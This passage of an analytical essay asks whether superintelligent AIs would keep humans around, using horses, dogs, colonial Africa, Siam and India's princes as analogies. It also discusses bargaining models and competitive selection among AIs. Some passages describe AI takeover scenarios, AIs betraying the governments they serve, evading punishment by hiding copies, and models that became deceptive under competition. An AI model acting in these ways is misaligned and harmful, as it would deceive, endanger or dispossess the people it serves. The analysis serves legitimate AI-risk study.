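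The same could happen to a person. Suppose an AI can do a person's daily work for 50 cents, even in the job where AI's lead is smallest. An employer who cared only about cost would pay the person no more than that. If food and shelter cost $5 a day, the person could find work but couldn't live on the wage. A defence of comparative advantage on Econlib concedes that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains from trade.

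AI would also make many goods cheaper, which would help. Tractors did this for horses, as the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. But a horse also needs shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, and these probably didn't get cheaper at the same rate. For humans, land might be what stays expensive. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett suggests that a growing population of AIs could bid up the price of land until a person's wages no longer bought enough food. If all workers were human, hunger would reduce their number and wages would recover. AIs don't eat, so wages could stay below what a human needs. He guesses the chance of this is one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred.

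Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that people are in a much better position than horses were. Engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, whereas AI's lead over people varies a lot from job to job, which leaves people more room to specialise. Unlike horses, people can also use new tools. Farmers still earn a living although food has become very cheap, because each of them produces far more with a tractor.

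The argument about tools depends on how fast they improve. A simple model in the discussion below the essay on horse employment lets investors choose between equipment for human workers and machines that need no workers. If a third of the income from human-operated production goes to the owners of equipment, the model implies that

wage growth ≈ 1.5 × improvement in human-operated production − 0.5 × improvement in full automation.

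If full automation improves by 10 percent a year and human-operated production by 4 percent, wages rise by 1 percent a year. If human-operated production improves by only 2 percent, wages fall by 2 percent a year and lose almost two thirds of their value in fifty years. Wages fall in the second case because investors stop buying equipment for people and buy robots instead. Tabarrok's argument could hold for decades and still fail for superintelligence, because a superintelligent AI could drive the tractor without a person.

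Competition among farmers made the horses' position worse. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South that found tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. A farmer who kept a full team out of kindness had to sell crops at the same price as neighbours who used tractors. Millions of farms owned America's horses, and none could dominate the rest, but this did not keep most of the horses in work.

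Having many keepers did help a few horses. Amish farmers, who restrict modern technology for religious reasons, still use horses for transport. One commenter on the essay jokes that, from a horse's perspective, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. When there are many keepers, a few are more likely to have unusual values, but those few may have room for only a small part of the population.

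### What breeding did to dogs

Dogs show what can happen to an animal that people still want. Most modern breeds are less than 200 years old. Breeders typically started with a few dogs that had the size, coat or face they wanted. Later they closed the studbooks, so only the descendants of registered dogs could join the breed.

Most pedigree dog breeds are severely inbred. Geneticists measure inbreeding as the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene both come from the same copy in a shared ancestor. This chance is about 6 percent for the child of first cousins and 25 percent for the child of a brother and sister. *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health* (Bannasch, Famula and colleagues, 2021) used genetic tests of 49,378 dogs to estimate it for 227 breeds. The average was 24.9 percent, about the same as if the parents were siblings, and only twelve breeds were below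 10 percent.

Bannasch and colleagues compared these figures with pet insurance records, mostly from Sweden. Breeds with inbreeding above 25 percent needed veterinary care 29 percent more often than mixed-breed dogs. Flat-faced breeds needed it about 21 percent more often than other breeds. The comparison uses breed averages, so it can't show how much inbreeding harms a particular dog. A few highly inbred breeds, such as the basenji, are fairly healthy.

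Some dog breeds now often need surgery to give birth. In the owner survey reported in *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship*, over 40 percent of the female Bulldogs and French Bulldogs used for breeding had needed at least one caesarean. For Pugs, the figure was about 15 percent. Without vets, many of these mothers and puppies would presumably die, and the breeds would change or disappear.

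Life with humans has also changed how dogs behave, though exactly how is unclear. In an experiment in *Wolves Are Better Imitators of Conspecifics than Dogs*, wolves and dogs with the same upbringing watched another animal open a box by working a lever. Every wolf then opened the box on its first attempt, but only four of the dogs did, and only two of those managed it more than once. Dogs also do worse than wolves at solving problems on their own. One explanation is that they rely on people, but they might also be less persistent or try fewer approaches, as Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task*.

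The best-known claim about dogs' looks has not held up well. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, found that dogs have a muscle for raising the inner eyebrow that wolves don't consistently have. They suggested that people had favoured dogs with the sad expression it produces. But *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too* describes the same ability in coyotes, which nobody has domesticated. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, also concluded that such muscles don't seem to be unique to dogs. People may have bred dogs to be appealing, but this muscle is poor evidence of it.

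Dogs without an owner often have short lives. *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues, 2016) reports a five-year study of 364 puppies born to free-ranging dogs in West Bengal, which live mainly on waste left by people. Only about 19 percent of the puppies survived to breeding age, and people contributed to 63 percent of the deaths. These dogs could go where they liked and choose their own mates, but their food and survival still depended largely on humans.

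### What similar treatment would mean for people

An AI that kept humans as people keep dogs would probably control births, and it could do so without violence. On the Maryland part of Assateague Island, the National Park Service has used contraceptive injections to keep a herd of wild horses at about 150 adults. An AI might likewise make everyone infertile by default and issue permits for children when it wanted more people.

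The AI might then give more permits to cheerful, trusting people who seldom complained. Dog breeders can produce a new generation every two or three years, so 200 years of breeding is about 80 generations, which would take about 2,000 years in humans. Choosing among embryos or editing genes could be much faster and would avoid inbreeding, so the people might be healthier than Bulldogs. They would also say they were happy, but this would be hard to interpret if the AI had bred them to say so.

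Medicine could make people more dependent while keeping them healthy. If AI doctors managed every birth and corrected every defect, humans might after many generations be unable to reproduce without them. People might also lose the ability to repair machines or settle serious disputes if they never had to. Anyone no AI looked after could end up like the dogs in West Bengal, free to wander and living on scraps.

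Giving people their own territory, as *Zoopolis* proposes for wild animals, might prevent some of this. American wild horses have had something like it since 1971, when a law put herds on federal land under the protection of the Bureau of Land Management. The bureau sets a maximum number of animals for each area and removes the surplus. Kilby reports that in March 2006 about 32,000 horses and burros lived on the range, 4,000 more than the target, and another 26,000 lived in holding facilities.

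At first the government kept unadopted horses for life. Holding them was expensive, and by 2005 it took up about half of the programme's $39.6 million budget. Because of the cost, Congress removed part of the horses' three-decade-old legal protection in December 2004. The bureau could then sell horses that nobody would adopt, and buyers could do as they liked with them.

### Would an AI want humans in particular?

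Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that humans would fare even as well as horses. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that most of the remaining horses survive because people like them. They add that people would keep even fewer real horses if they could buy an artificial one that was cheaper to own, more fun to ride and more affectionate.

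People who wanted canine company bred wolves into dogs, which are friendlier, more convenient and in some cases unable to give birth without help. An AI that wanted companions could similarly design something that was better company than a human and used less energy. Free humans, who argue and want things of their own, might be far from its ideal.

But people sometimes want the original animal even when a substitute exists. Motorcycles are faster and cheaper to keep than horses, but riders still pay for horses because the remaining jobs, such as racing and pony rides, require one. People have also returned wolves to places where earlier generations exterminated them. An AI might similarly want to keep humans because they made it, or because it cared about them as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly if companies race to build it, and they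 expect it to find a better use for the matter and energy that people need.

### Animals that are still useful

Being useful can protect a weaker species better than being liked. Almond growers in California rent honeybee hives every year because their trees need pollinating and no machine does it as cheaply. A colony can also abandon a hive that doesn't suit it, which gives the bees a little bargaining power and beekeepers a reason to make the hive comfortable.

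However, being useful to humans can make a species secure without giving its members good lives. There are more than twenty billion chickens in the world because people eat them and their eggs, but those raised for meat usually live for only a few weeks.

Humans would be in the bees' position only if they provided something that AIs needed and couldn't produce more cheaply themselves, such as the data-centre maintenance that Salib and Goldstein have in mind. The bees would lose their protection if somebody built a good enough pollinating robot, and AIs would be far better than almond growers at inventing substitutes.

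### Where the comparison fails

Unlike horses, which had no stake in the machines that replaced them, people start out owning nearly everything and can take part in politics. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, ended his comparison of people with horses by observing that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and top up people's incomes so that everyone shared the remaining work. The average week in American manufacturing had already fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s while pay rose. Horses couldn't negotiate shorter hours, and their owners had less reason to keep them as their work disappeared.

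People are designing AI, whereas horses had no part in designing the engine. People can therefore try to make AI care about them, or decide not to build the most dangerous kinds. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, but it helps only if people act before AIs are designing their own successors.

Another difference makes the human case worse. Tractors replaced horses, but farmers decided what to do with the horses afterwards, and some farmers were fond of theirs. If humans stayed in control of AI, people who lost their jobs would likewise depend on other people. In the pet outcome, the AIs that replaced human workers would also decide what happened to those workers.

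## Small states among great powers: does rivalry protect the weak?

Unlike horses, small states can sign treaties and play stronger powers off against each other, and some have survived for centuries beside neighbours strong enough to conquer them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had such states in mind when they suggested that people could have influence in coalitions of AIs. The age of European empires is a hard test of this idea, because the great powers were constant rivals and far stronger than the peoples they dealt with.

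### Africa: rivals who divided the land by treaty

European governments ruled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914. Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, Italy and King Leopold II of Belgium competed for it without ever going to war with one another over it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments agreed that a power claiming a new stretch of African coast must notify the others and keep enough order there to protect existing rights. No African ruler took part. Pairs of European governments drew most of the borders over the next twenty years or so, although many people believe the conference did.

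At first, African rulers had some bargaining power because European governments wanted their signatures on treaties. In "Treaties, Borders, and the Partition of Africa" (1966), the political scientist Saadia Touval described how these governments used the treaties as evidence in their disputes with one another. A ruler courted by both French and German agents could hold out for better terms. That bargaining power lasted only while the Europeans disagreed, because once two governments had settled a border, neither needed the ruler's consent to it.

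Having a powerful friend was not much safer. Sultan Barghash of Zanzibar claimed a large part of the East African mainland and counted on Britain to protect him. When German agents began signing treaties there in 1884, he asked Britain for help. But Britain wanted German support over Egypt, and in 1886 the two governments left the sultan a coastal strip ten miles deep and divided the land behind it between themselves. Four years later Britain gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland, and in return Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar itself.

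Rivals can also help the weak by selling them weapons. In 1890 the powers agreed, in a treaty against the slave trade, to restrict sales of modern firearms in tropical Africa, which cut off much of this supply. AIs could similarly agree to embargo the air filters and sensors that Buterin hopes to get from the second-strongest AI.

Ethiopia was the main exception. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles from competing European suppliers, and in 1896 his army of about 100,000 men routed an Italian invasion force at Adwa. The rivalry helped him, but he already had a large army and a working state. The protection was also temporary. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy negotiated a treaty about their interests in Ethiopia without him, and in 1936 Italy conquered the country.

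### Siam: independent, but smaller

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina and never became a colony. It offered Britain and France a buffer that saved them from sharing a long frontier, where a quarrel between local officers might have started a war. It also offered them a government that could keep order, sell rice and teak, and carry out the treaties it signed.

This did not stop the French from sending gunboats up the river to Bangkok in 1893 and demanding the land east of the Mekong, most of present-day Laos. The Siamese hoped for British help, but London advised them to accept. Three years later, in an agreement that did not include Siam, Britain and France promised each other not to send troops into Siam's central river basin, where most of its trade was. The promise protected the centre because neither power wanted the other to have it, but the outlying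 provinces were left exposed.

Siam's position became less valuable in 1904, when Britain and France settled their main colonial disputes. Siam gave up more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. What it got in return included a railway loan and more authority over foreigners in Siam, whom its courts had not been allowed to try. By a common estimate, Siam lost about 456,000 square kilometres in all, nearly as much as it kept.

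The historian Thongchai Winichakul disputes this way of counting in *Siam Mapped* (1994). Much of the lost land had belonged to small local rulers who paid tribute to two or three stronger neighbours at once. Siam was competing with France to absorb them, and Thongchai regards these rulers as the real losers. Before modern borders, they had survived by keeping several overlords satisfied, which became impossible when the overlords decided that each piece of land must belong to only one of them.

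Humans might keep a territory of their own, as Siam did, if fighting over it would do rival AIs too much harm. A buffer is useful to neighbours who fear an accidental clash, but AIs that could watch each other closely might not need one, or might prefer it uninhabited. Whether humans would be more like Siam or like the small rulers between Siam and France depends largely on whether they could still run a state of their own.

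### The Indian princes: a promise that lasted 21 years

When Britain left India in 1947, more than 550 princes ruled about two fifths of India's land and a quarter of its people. Britain had stopped annexing their states after the rebellion of 1857, when many princes stayed loyal and helped British rule survive. It protected them for the next ninety years because they were useful allies. Once it decided to leave, it no longer needed them and let its treaties with them lapse.

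For a few weeks the princes near the new border could play India and Pakistan off against each other. In *The Story of the Integration of the Indian States* (1956), V. P. Menon, the civil servant who negotiated for India, writes that Muhammad Ali Jinnah, the founder of Pakistan, offered the young Maharaja of Jodhpur whatever terms he cared to write down. India then promised the maharaja food for famine districts, freedom to import arms and a railway to the coast. He joined India, and less than two years later his state was absorbed into the new state of Rajasthan.

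Most princes first gave India control of defence, foreign affairs and communications, and then gave up their states altogether. In exchange, the government promised them annual tax-free payments called privy purses, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. The ruler of Mysore received 2.6 million rupees a year, while one minor ruler received 192 rupees. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister in charge, thought this a small price for taking over the states with so little bloodshed. He warned in 1949 that people would soon forget how serious the problem had looked two years earlier.

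By the late 1960s the princes had nothing left that the government needed. A constitutional amendment to abolish the payments passed the lower house of parliament in 1970 but fell a fraction of a vote short of the necessary two thirds in the upper house. The government then withdrew recognition of the princes by presidential order, but the Supreme Court overturned the order. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an election, won a large majority and ended the payments by constitutional amendment in December 1971.

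The payments were a tiny part of the national budget, but that didn't protect the princes, because hostility to inherited privilege mattered more than the money. The courts helped them only until their opponents had enough votes to change the constitution.

The princes did, however, keep much of their private property, and several turned palaces into hotels or won seats in parliament. Their ordinary rights as owners and citizens lasted better than the special promise. A government can break a promise to a few hundred princes without alarming anyone else. The princes' experience fits Hanson's advice that humans should share property law with AIs.

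### When a small share of power is decisive

A weak party can sometimes decide which side wins if the others are evenly divided. Political scientists measure this by listing every possible combination of the other parties and counting the minorities that the weak party could turn into a majority by joining.

Suppose that power can be added up like votes and that any coalition with more than half of it gets its way. If humans have 1 percent and five AIs have 19.8 percent each, any three AIs have 59.4 percent and win without human help. Any two have 39.6 percent and lose even with human help, so humans never change the outcome.

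If four AIs hold 24.75 percent each and humans hold the remaining 1 percent, any two AIs have 49.5 percent together, and adding the humans gives them a majority of 50.5 percent. Of the sixteen possible combinations of the AIs, including none and all four, six contain exactly two. Humans are decisive in those six, as often as any one of the AIs.

| Shares of power | Humans decisive | Each AI decisive |
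|---|---|---|
| Five AIs with 19.8% each, humans 1% | 0 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Four AIs with 24.75% each, humans 1% | 6 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| AIs with 27%, 24%, 24% and 24%, humans 1% | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 for the strongest, 4 of 16 for the others |

This influence is fragile. In the last row, one AI gains just over two percentage points at the others' expense, and humans go from being as important as any AI to having no influence. With an odd number of equal AIs, humans are decisive only if they are stronger than a single AI.

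Luxembourg had a vote in the early European Economic Community, but under the usual rule for majority votes between 1958 and 1973, it could never change the result. A proposal needed 12 of 17 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Since all the others had even numbers of votes, they could never be exactly one vote short. Luxembourg still had influence where decisions had to be unanimous, because the larger countries had agreed to give every member a veto.

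Even in a perfect tie, superintelligences might not ask humans to break it. Two pairs of AIs bidding for human support could promise humans a great deal for 1 percent of the power. All four would be better off agreeing not to bid. They could split the disputed resources equally or decide at random who gets them, and share what they would have given the humans.

Real power also doesn't work quite like votes. An alliance with 50.5 percent of the world's weapons is not certain to beat one with 49.5 percent, and both would probably suffer terrible losses. An AI that wanted to avoid such a war would gain more from settling with the other side than from having a human ally. Small states have the most influence where larger ones have already agreed to count votes and accept the result, so people would need to secure such rules before the AIs stopped needing human help.

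### Would rival AIs make deals with each other?

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, compared humans to colonised peoples in a comment he quotes again in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*. He observed that European powers constantly fought each other, yet divided up much of the world fairly peacefully. He imagined a Native American who, reasoning like Hanson, expected his people to benefit from the laws that kept the peace in Europe. They would register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. Kokotajlo thought this would have been a disastrous mistake.

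He expects AIs to exclude humans even if AIs are no better than people at cooperating. He grants that humans and most of the AIs might ally to defeat one AI, but the allies would then have to choose their next target. As the AIs grew stronger, humans would become more of a burden to their allies. Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion in a passage quoted in the thread. He argues that humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences and so can't join their agreements. Twenty superintelligences with different goals, he says, would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

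A sceptic in the discussion objected that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out as the servants of particular horses. Kokotajlo replied with a story about Atlantis, an island with ancient Greek technology and cliffs too high to invade, which European explorers find in 1500. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, but their religion forbids them to understand European ideas. By 1800 the Europeans on the island outnumber them a hundred to one and run the whole economy, although they all came on Atlantean terms. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

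The story is persuasive about 1800 but less persuasive about 1500, when the Atlanteans controlled every landing place and could have limited how many Europeans came. The Atlanteans lost their advantage by letting the newcomers multiply.

AIs might also have ways to cooperate that people lack. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and each may miss opportunities because it doesn't know what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because they could create a third AI to pursue what both of them wanted. If one had 60 percent of their combined power and the other 40, the new AI might give their goals weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

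If the AIs merged, they would not need courts to keep the peace between them, so people could no longer rely on those courts for protection. The merged AI would give weight to human goals only if one of the original AIs cared about people or if people had something to contribute.

Merging might be harder than it sounds, because a neural network's goals may not be stored in one place where another AI can read them, and each side would have to trust that the new AI had the agreed goals. Ordinary deals could be difficult too, since a program that can hide copies of itself around the world is hard to punish for breaking its word. AIs with very different minds might also be worse at predicting one another than people are.

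On the other hand, any deal may involve only a few parties. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggested that one to five companies might each have one to three leading AIs, each running as a million copies. About ten minds would then decide almost everything, and they could negotiate far more easily than ten million separate parties could.

In one ending of AI 2027, the 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues that Buterin criticised, two AIs make such a deal. The United States and China are close to war, and each relies on its own superintelligence for advice. The two AIs help negotiate a peace treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, is supposed to serve both countries. It actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and once it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them.

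Humans do better in a follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). This time three AIs make the deal, and one of them, Elara-3, is loyal to the United States. The other two threaten to use conventional and biological weapons, but offer to leave the Earth alone in return for most of space. One gets 50 percent of space, the other gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 percent for America and its allies. The White House learns of the terms and accepts them, while most governments know only about a public arms treaty. The Chinese leaders eventually discover that their AI has betrayed them.

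Both scenarios are fiction, but the second shows how the aligned advocates that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for could do people a lot of good and still be poor negotiators. The two hostile AIs would probably lose a war, yet they get three quarters of space. They can demand that much because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill. An AI that didn't care about people could refuse more easily. Elara-3 is also as cautious as the humans it represents and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything.

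### Bargains between people and AIs

People could also try to make their own agreements with AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard theory of why states fight. War destroys things, so there is nearly always a peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. If they fight anyway, it is often because they disagree about who would win or don't trust each other to keep a deal.

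Suppose humans and AIs are dividing resources worth 100. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If they fight, humans can expect 70 − 10 = 60 and AIs can expect 30 − 10 = 20. Any agreement that gives humans between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both sides than war.

Suppose everyone expects the AIs to be stronger next year, with a 70 percent chance of winning. The AIs could then expect 60 from a war, and would reject any deal that left humans with more than 40. Humans would have little reason to trust a promise made today to give them 70 if the AIs could renegotiate it in a year. Humans who foresaw this might attack now, while they could still expect 60. The AIs might not want to fight, but they could not make their promise believable. The princes faced the same shift in power, though they could not realistically fight India.

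Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AIs improve, which would keep the balance of power from changing quickly. He also wants better ways to measure what AIs can do, so that humans and AIs are less likely to disagree about who would win a war. Human armies can agree to spare cities or stop at a river, but AIs may have no cities or land to spare in return. He therefore considers giving AIs territory, as well as letting them take part in democratic politics.

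His theory is about AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. He says it would not apply to dramatically stronger ones, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 99 percent and their losses from a war were only 0.1, the theory would guarantee humans at most about 1 percent of the resources, and nothing if humans' own losses from a war would be greater than that.

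Regular trade would give both sides a different reason for peace, which is why Salib and Goldstein (2026) want AIs to have legal rights. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, explains that a peace based only on promises could collapse after the slightest change in the balance of power. Under contract law, each side would keep earning from the other, and an attack would end those earnings.

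Suppose that an AI gains 10 a year from trading with people and could seize 100 by attacking them. If it discounts the future by 5 percent a year, the trade is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, so it does better to keep trading. If people's goods and services lose value and the gain falls to 2 a year, the trade is worth only 40, and the AI does better to attack. India's princes had already given up their states in return for yearly payments, so India lost nothing more by ending the payments. Siam kept selling rice, so the powers that wanted it had a continuing reason to leave the country in working order.

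The contracts would also need courts that both sides obeyed. AXRP's *44* (2025), an interview with Salib, discusses what counts as a single AI. If a system can run a million copies of itself, a court has to know whether a contract with one copy binds the rest, and which of them to punish for breaking it.

### Starting from the stronger side

Unlike Africa's rulers, who never controlled how many gunboats Europe built, humans still own the data centres and the factories that make AI chips, and they write the laws. For now they can offer an AI things that other AIs can't easily provide, such as legal protection or money in a bank.

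If several misaligned AIs were planning to seize power, one of them could side with people and report the others in return for a reward. A human government could back its offer with courts and a record of keeping contracts. The plotters would have only one another's promises to rely on, and each would know the others were willing to deceive their makers. An AI with modest wants might well prefer the government's offer.

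An AI that wanted a large share of the universe might not inform on other AIs, because humans are unlikely to offer it that much. Humans would also have to understand the accusation, which would get harder as the AIs became more capable. Even a reliable informer might help only while people could offer it something in return.

*Cooperation with and between AGI's* uses cats to illustrate what happens when only the stronger party can organise. Cats are good at getting food and medical care from individual humans. But humans have agreed that cats should be spayed, vets make it easy to arrange, and no cat can influence that decision by charming its owner. People could likewise get excellent treatment from their own AIs while the AIs settled the larger questions with one another.

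Kokotajlo agrees that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, but says humans will waste it unless they solve alignment or limit what AIs can do. Such an advantage can disappear quickly, as it did for the princes. They had the most leverage in the summer of 1947, when India urgently needed their signatures, but most of them negotiated their pensions in 1948 and 1949, after they had handed over defence and foreign affairs.

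## Competing AIs: would any of them still care about humans?

India's princes lost their pensions once the government no longer needed anything from them. If superintelligent AIs needed nothing from people, people would survive only if some AI wanted to keep them, just as a dog gets a home only if somebody wants a dog. Developers would presumably try to make their AIs want this. But the AIs would compete for years or centuries, and an AI that spent money on people would have less to spend on keeping up with its rivals.

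### Why kindness might die out

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described this danger in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrificed children. Alexander uses the name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value to keep up.

In "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander imagines rats arriving on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. Their population grows to ten thousand, the most the island can feed. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and raises more young than the artists do. After enough generations, no rat makes art. If AIs competed for energy and computers in a similar way, care for humans could disappear for the same reason.

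A dozen AIs could all be fond of humans and still cut their spending on them every year, because each was afraid of falling behind the others. Alexander also describes a similar situation, in which everyone in a country must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. Every citizen hates the rule, but each obeys for fear of the others.

Alexander thinks four things have protected people from the worst effects of competition. They have recently had more resources than they needed to survive. Their bodies have limits, so a slave-owner who never let his slaves sleep would get less work out of them. Firms have to please workers and customers, and politicians have to please voters. Laws and customs can stop everyone at once from competing in some harmful way.

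He expects technology to weaken these protections. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to pay wages that attract pickers, but if a robot could pick coffee more cheaply, the owner would no longer have a business reason to care how the pickers live. AIs that could copy themselves in minutes would also use up spare resources much faster than people do.

The remaining option is coordination. Alexander proposes a drastic form of it, in which a single superintelligence with human values acts as gardener over the whole universe. He prefers one AI because many would have to compete, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many because a single ruler might be misaligned. An agreement among the AIs to keep supporting people might work without a single ruler, as long as each could check that the others were contributing their share.

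Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar case from evolutionary biology in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He points out that natural selection doesn't require genes. It happens in any population where members differ, new members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Among web browsers, for example, Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

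He expects selection to favour selfish AIs. By "selfish" he means only that an AI's behaviour helps it spread at others' expense. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mother will mate again sooner, which causes about a quarter of cub deaths. The lions act without malice, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Selection could favour selfish AIs in the same way. For example, a firm might tell its AI not to get caught breaking the law, rather than not to break it. That AI would have more options than a scrupulous one, so the firm might earn more and buy more copies.

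Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Let z be the share of an AI's resources that it spends on humans, w the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ the average of w. Δz is the difference in z between an AI and its successors. The first term, which uses the covariance of w and z, measures selection. The second term is an average, written E, and measures changes made in producing the next generation.

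Suppose half of the AIs spend 10 percent of their resources on humans and leave 1.8 successors each, while the others spend nothing on humans and leave 2 each. If the successors are exact copies, the second term of the Price equation is zero and the first is −0.005 ÷ 1.9, so average spending falls from 5 percent to about 4.7 percent in one generation. After fifty generations, only about one AI in 200 spends anything on humans.

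The second term shows how people could prevent this. If developers restored the original concern for humans in each new generation, the losses would not build up. Hendrycks fears that people will lose this control when AIs design their own successors, possibly many generations in a few minutes.

People now do most of the selecting, as they did with dogs, and they generally want helpful, polite AIs. But an AI can also spread by merely seeming helpful. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects Alexander's essay with an experiment by Batu El and James Zou, who trained small language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Sales rose by 6.3 percent, but deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent. In simulated elections, a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The models did this even when instructed to be truthful. Real people might be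 harder to fool than simulated ones, but the experiment shows how competition for people's approval can make an AI less honest with them.

### Why competition might produce kindness

Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. The ocean holds a huge variety of plankton, even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in conditions that are much the same everywhere and one might expect a single best kind to have driven out the others. One reason for the variety is that when a species becomes very common, others do well by specialising in ways to counter it.

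Millidge's main example is humans, who evolved under the kind of competition that Alexander fears and still became capable of love, play and friendship. Groups whose members helped one another did better than lone individuals. Anger was useful because it made people punish cheats, and envy helped to stop any one person from becoming too powerful. Societies then developed ideas such as justice and honour, which encouraged each generation to cooperate. Millidge thinks a society of AIs might invent something similar. Today's language models also start with a good understanding of human values, because they learn from what people have written.

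Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes the related objection that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish. It argues that niceness could win if people were only 95 percent selfish, and that most social dilemmas are repeated, which favours cooperation.

A simple example shows why repetition encourages cooperation. Two AIs each gain 3 in every round in which both cooperate. If one cheats, it gains 5 in that round, but the other then stops cooperating and each gains only 1 per round from then on. Let p be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. An AI can expect to gain 3 ÷ (1 − p) in total if both keep cooperating, and 5 + p ÷ (1 − p) if it cheats now. Cooperating gains more whenever p is more than one half.

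The AIs stay honest with each other because an AI that is cheated will stop cooperating. People could make the same threat only if they had something to withhold. If they had nothing an AI needed, it would gain 5 in every round by cheating them, however long the relationship lasted.

### Would AIs be kind to humans too?

Millidge listed conditions under which competition leads to cooperative values. Four are especially important here, and AIs could meet them among themselves without meeting them in their dealings with people.

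| Condition | Between AIs | Between AIs and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Yes, while the balance lasts | No |
| Gains from trade | Usually, unless their goals conflict directly | At first, while people have something to sell |
| Memory and reputation | Very good, since AIs forget little and might read one another's code | AIs would remember what people did, but people could do little to an AI with a bad record |
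| Costly computation | Uncertain | Less likely, since people are easier to predict than other AIs |

People clearly fail the first condition. One reader of the talk pointed out that how people treat other animals suggests what could follow. Competition among people of similar power led them to cooperate a lot with each other, but it didn't stop them from keeping billions of chickens in poor conditions. In the same discussion, a defender of Millidge's argument accepted that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans".

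AIs' need for good relations with each other could protect humans indirectly. If other AIs disliked cruelty, an AI known for mistreating humans might find it harder to get partners. But this requires some of them to care about humans already, or to take cruelty as a sign that an AI would be a bad partner. Other AIs might consider an AI perfectly reliable if it always kept its promises to them, even if it never kept its promises to humans.

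The condition about computation may decide whether kindness among AIs extends to humans. Millidge thinks people follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" partly because they can't work out in each case whether stealing would benefit them. Such a simple rule also protects victims who could never retaliate. Similarly, people who have learned to pity a crying child may also pity a whimpering dog, although the dog can't return the favour. If AIs had to rely on equally broad rules, humans might benefit from kindness that had developed among AIs.

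Superintelligences might be able to calculate exactly when to help and when to betray. Millidge said such AIs could still have something like a civilisation, but they wouldn't have values in the sense moral philosophers mean. In that case they would have no general habit of kindness that humans could benefit from.

Another reader thought that this didn't require great intelligence. People often drop habits that stop being useful, as when a child learns to drive and stops asking their parents for lifts. An AI that cooperated only because it was useful would drop its allies just as easily. A friend wants the other person to do well and won't leave just because someone else would be more useful. Humans with nothing useful to offer would need that kind of attachment, but Millidge's argument gives more reason to expect alliances than friendship.

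Millidge admitted he had no good answers about what people should do. He suggested making as many AIs as possible well aligned, so that they would work together against the few that weren't. They wouldn't all need the same values, as long as the values they shared included treating humans decently.

He also said that the slowness of speech was keeping people from taking part in this future. His remedy, like Buterin's, is better brain-computer interfaces. People who could exchange thoughts directly with AIs would be more like junior partners than pets, but this idea also faces Wiblin's objection that the human part would only slow the AI down.

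Like Dai, Millidge thinks AIs might merge and combine their values. Humans would then have a strong reason to join early, while they still had a lot to offer.

### The price of keeping humans

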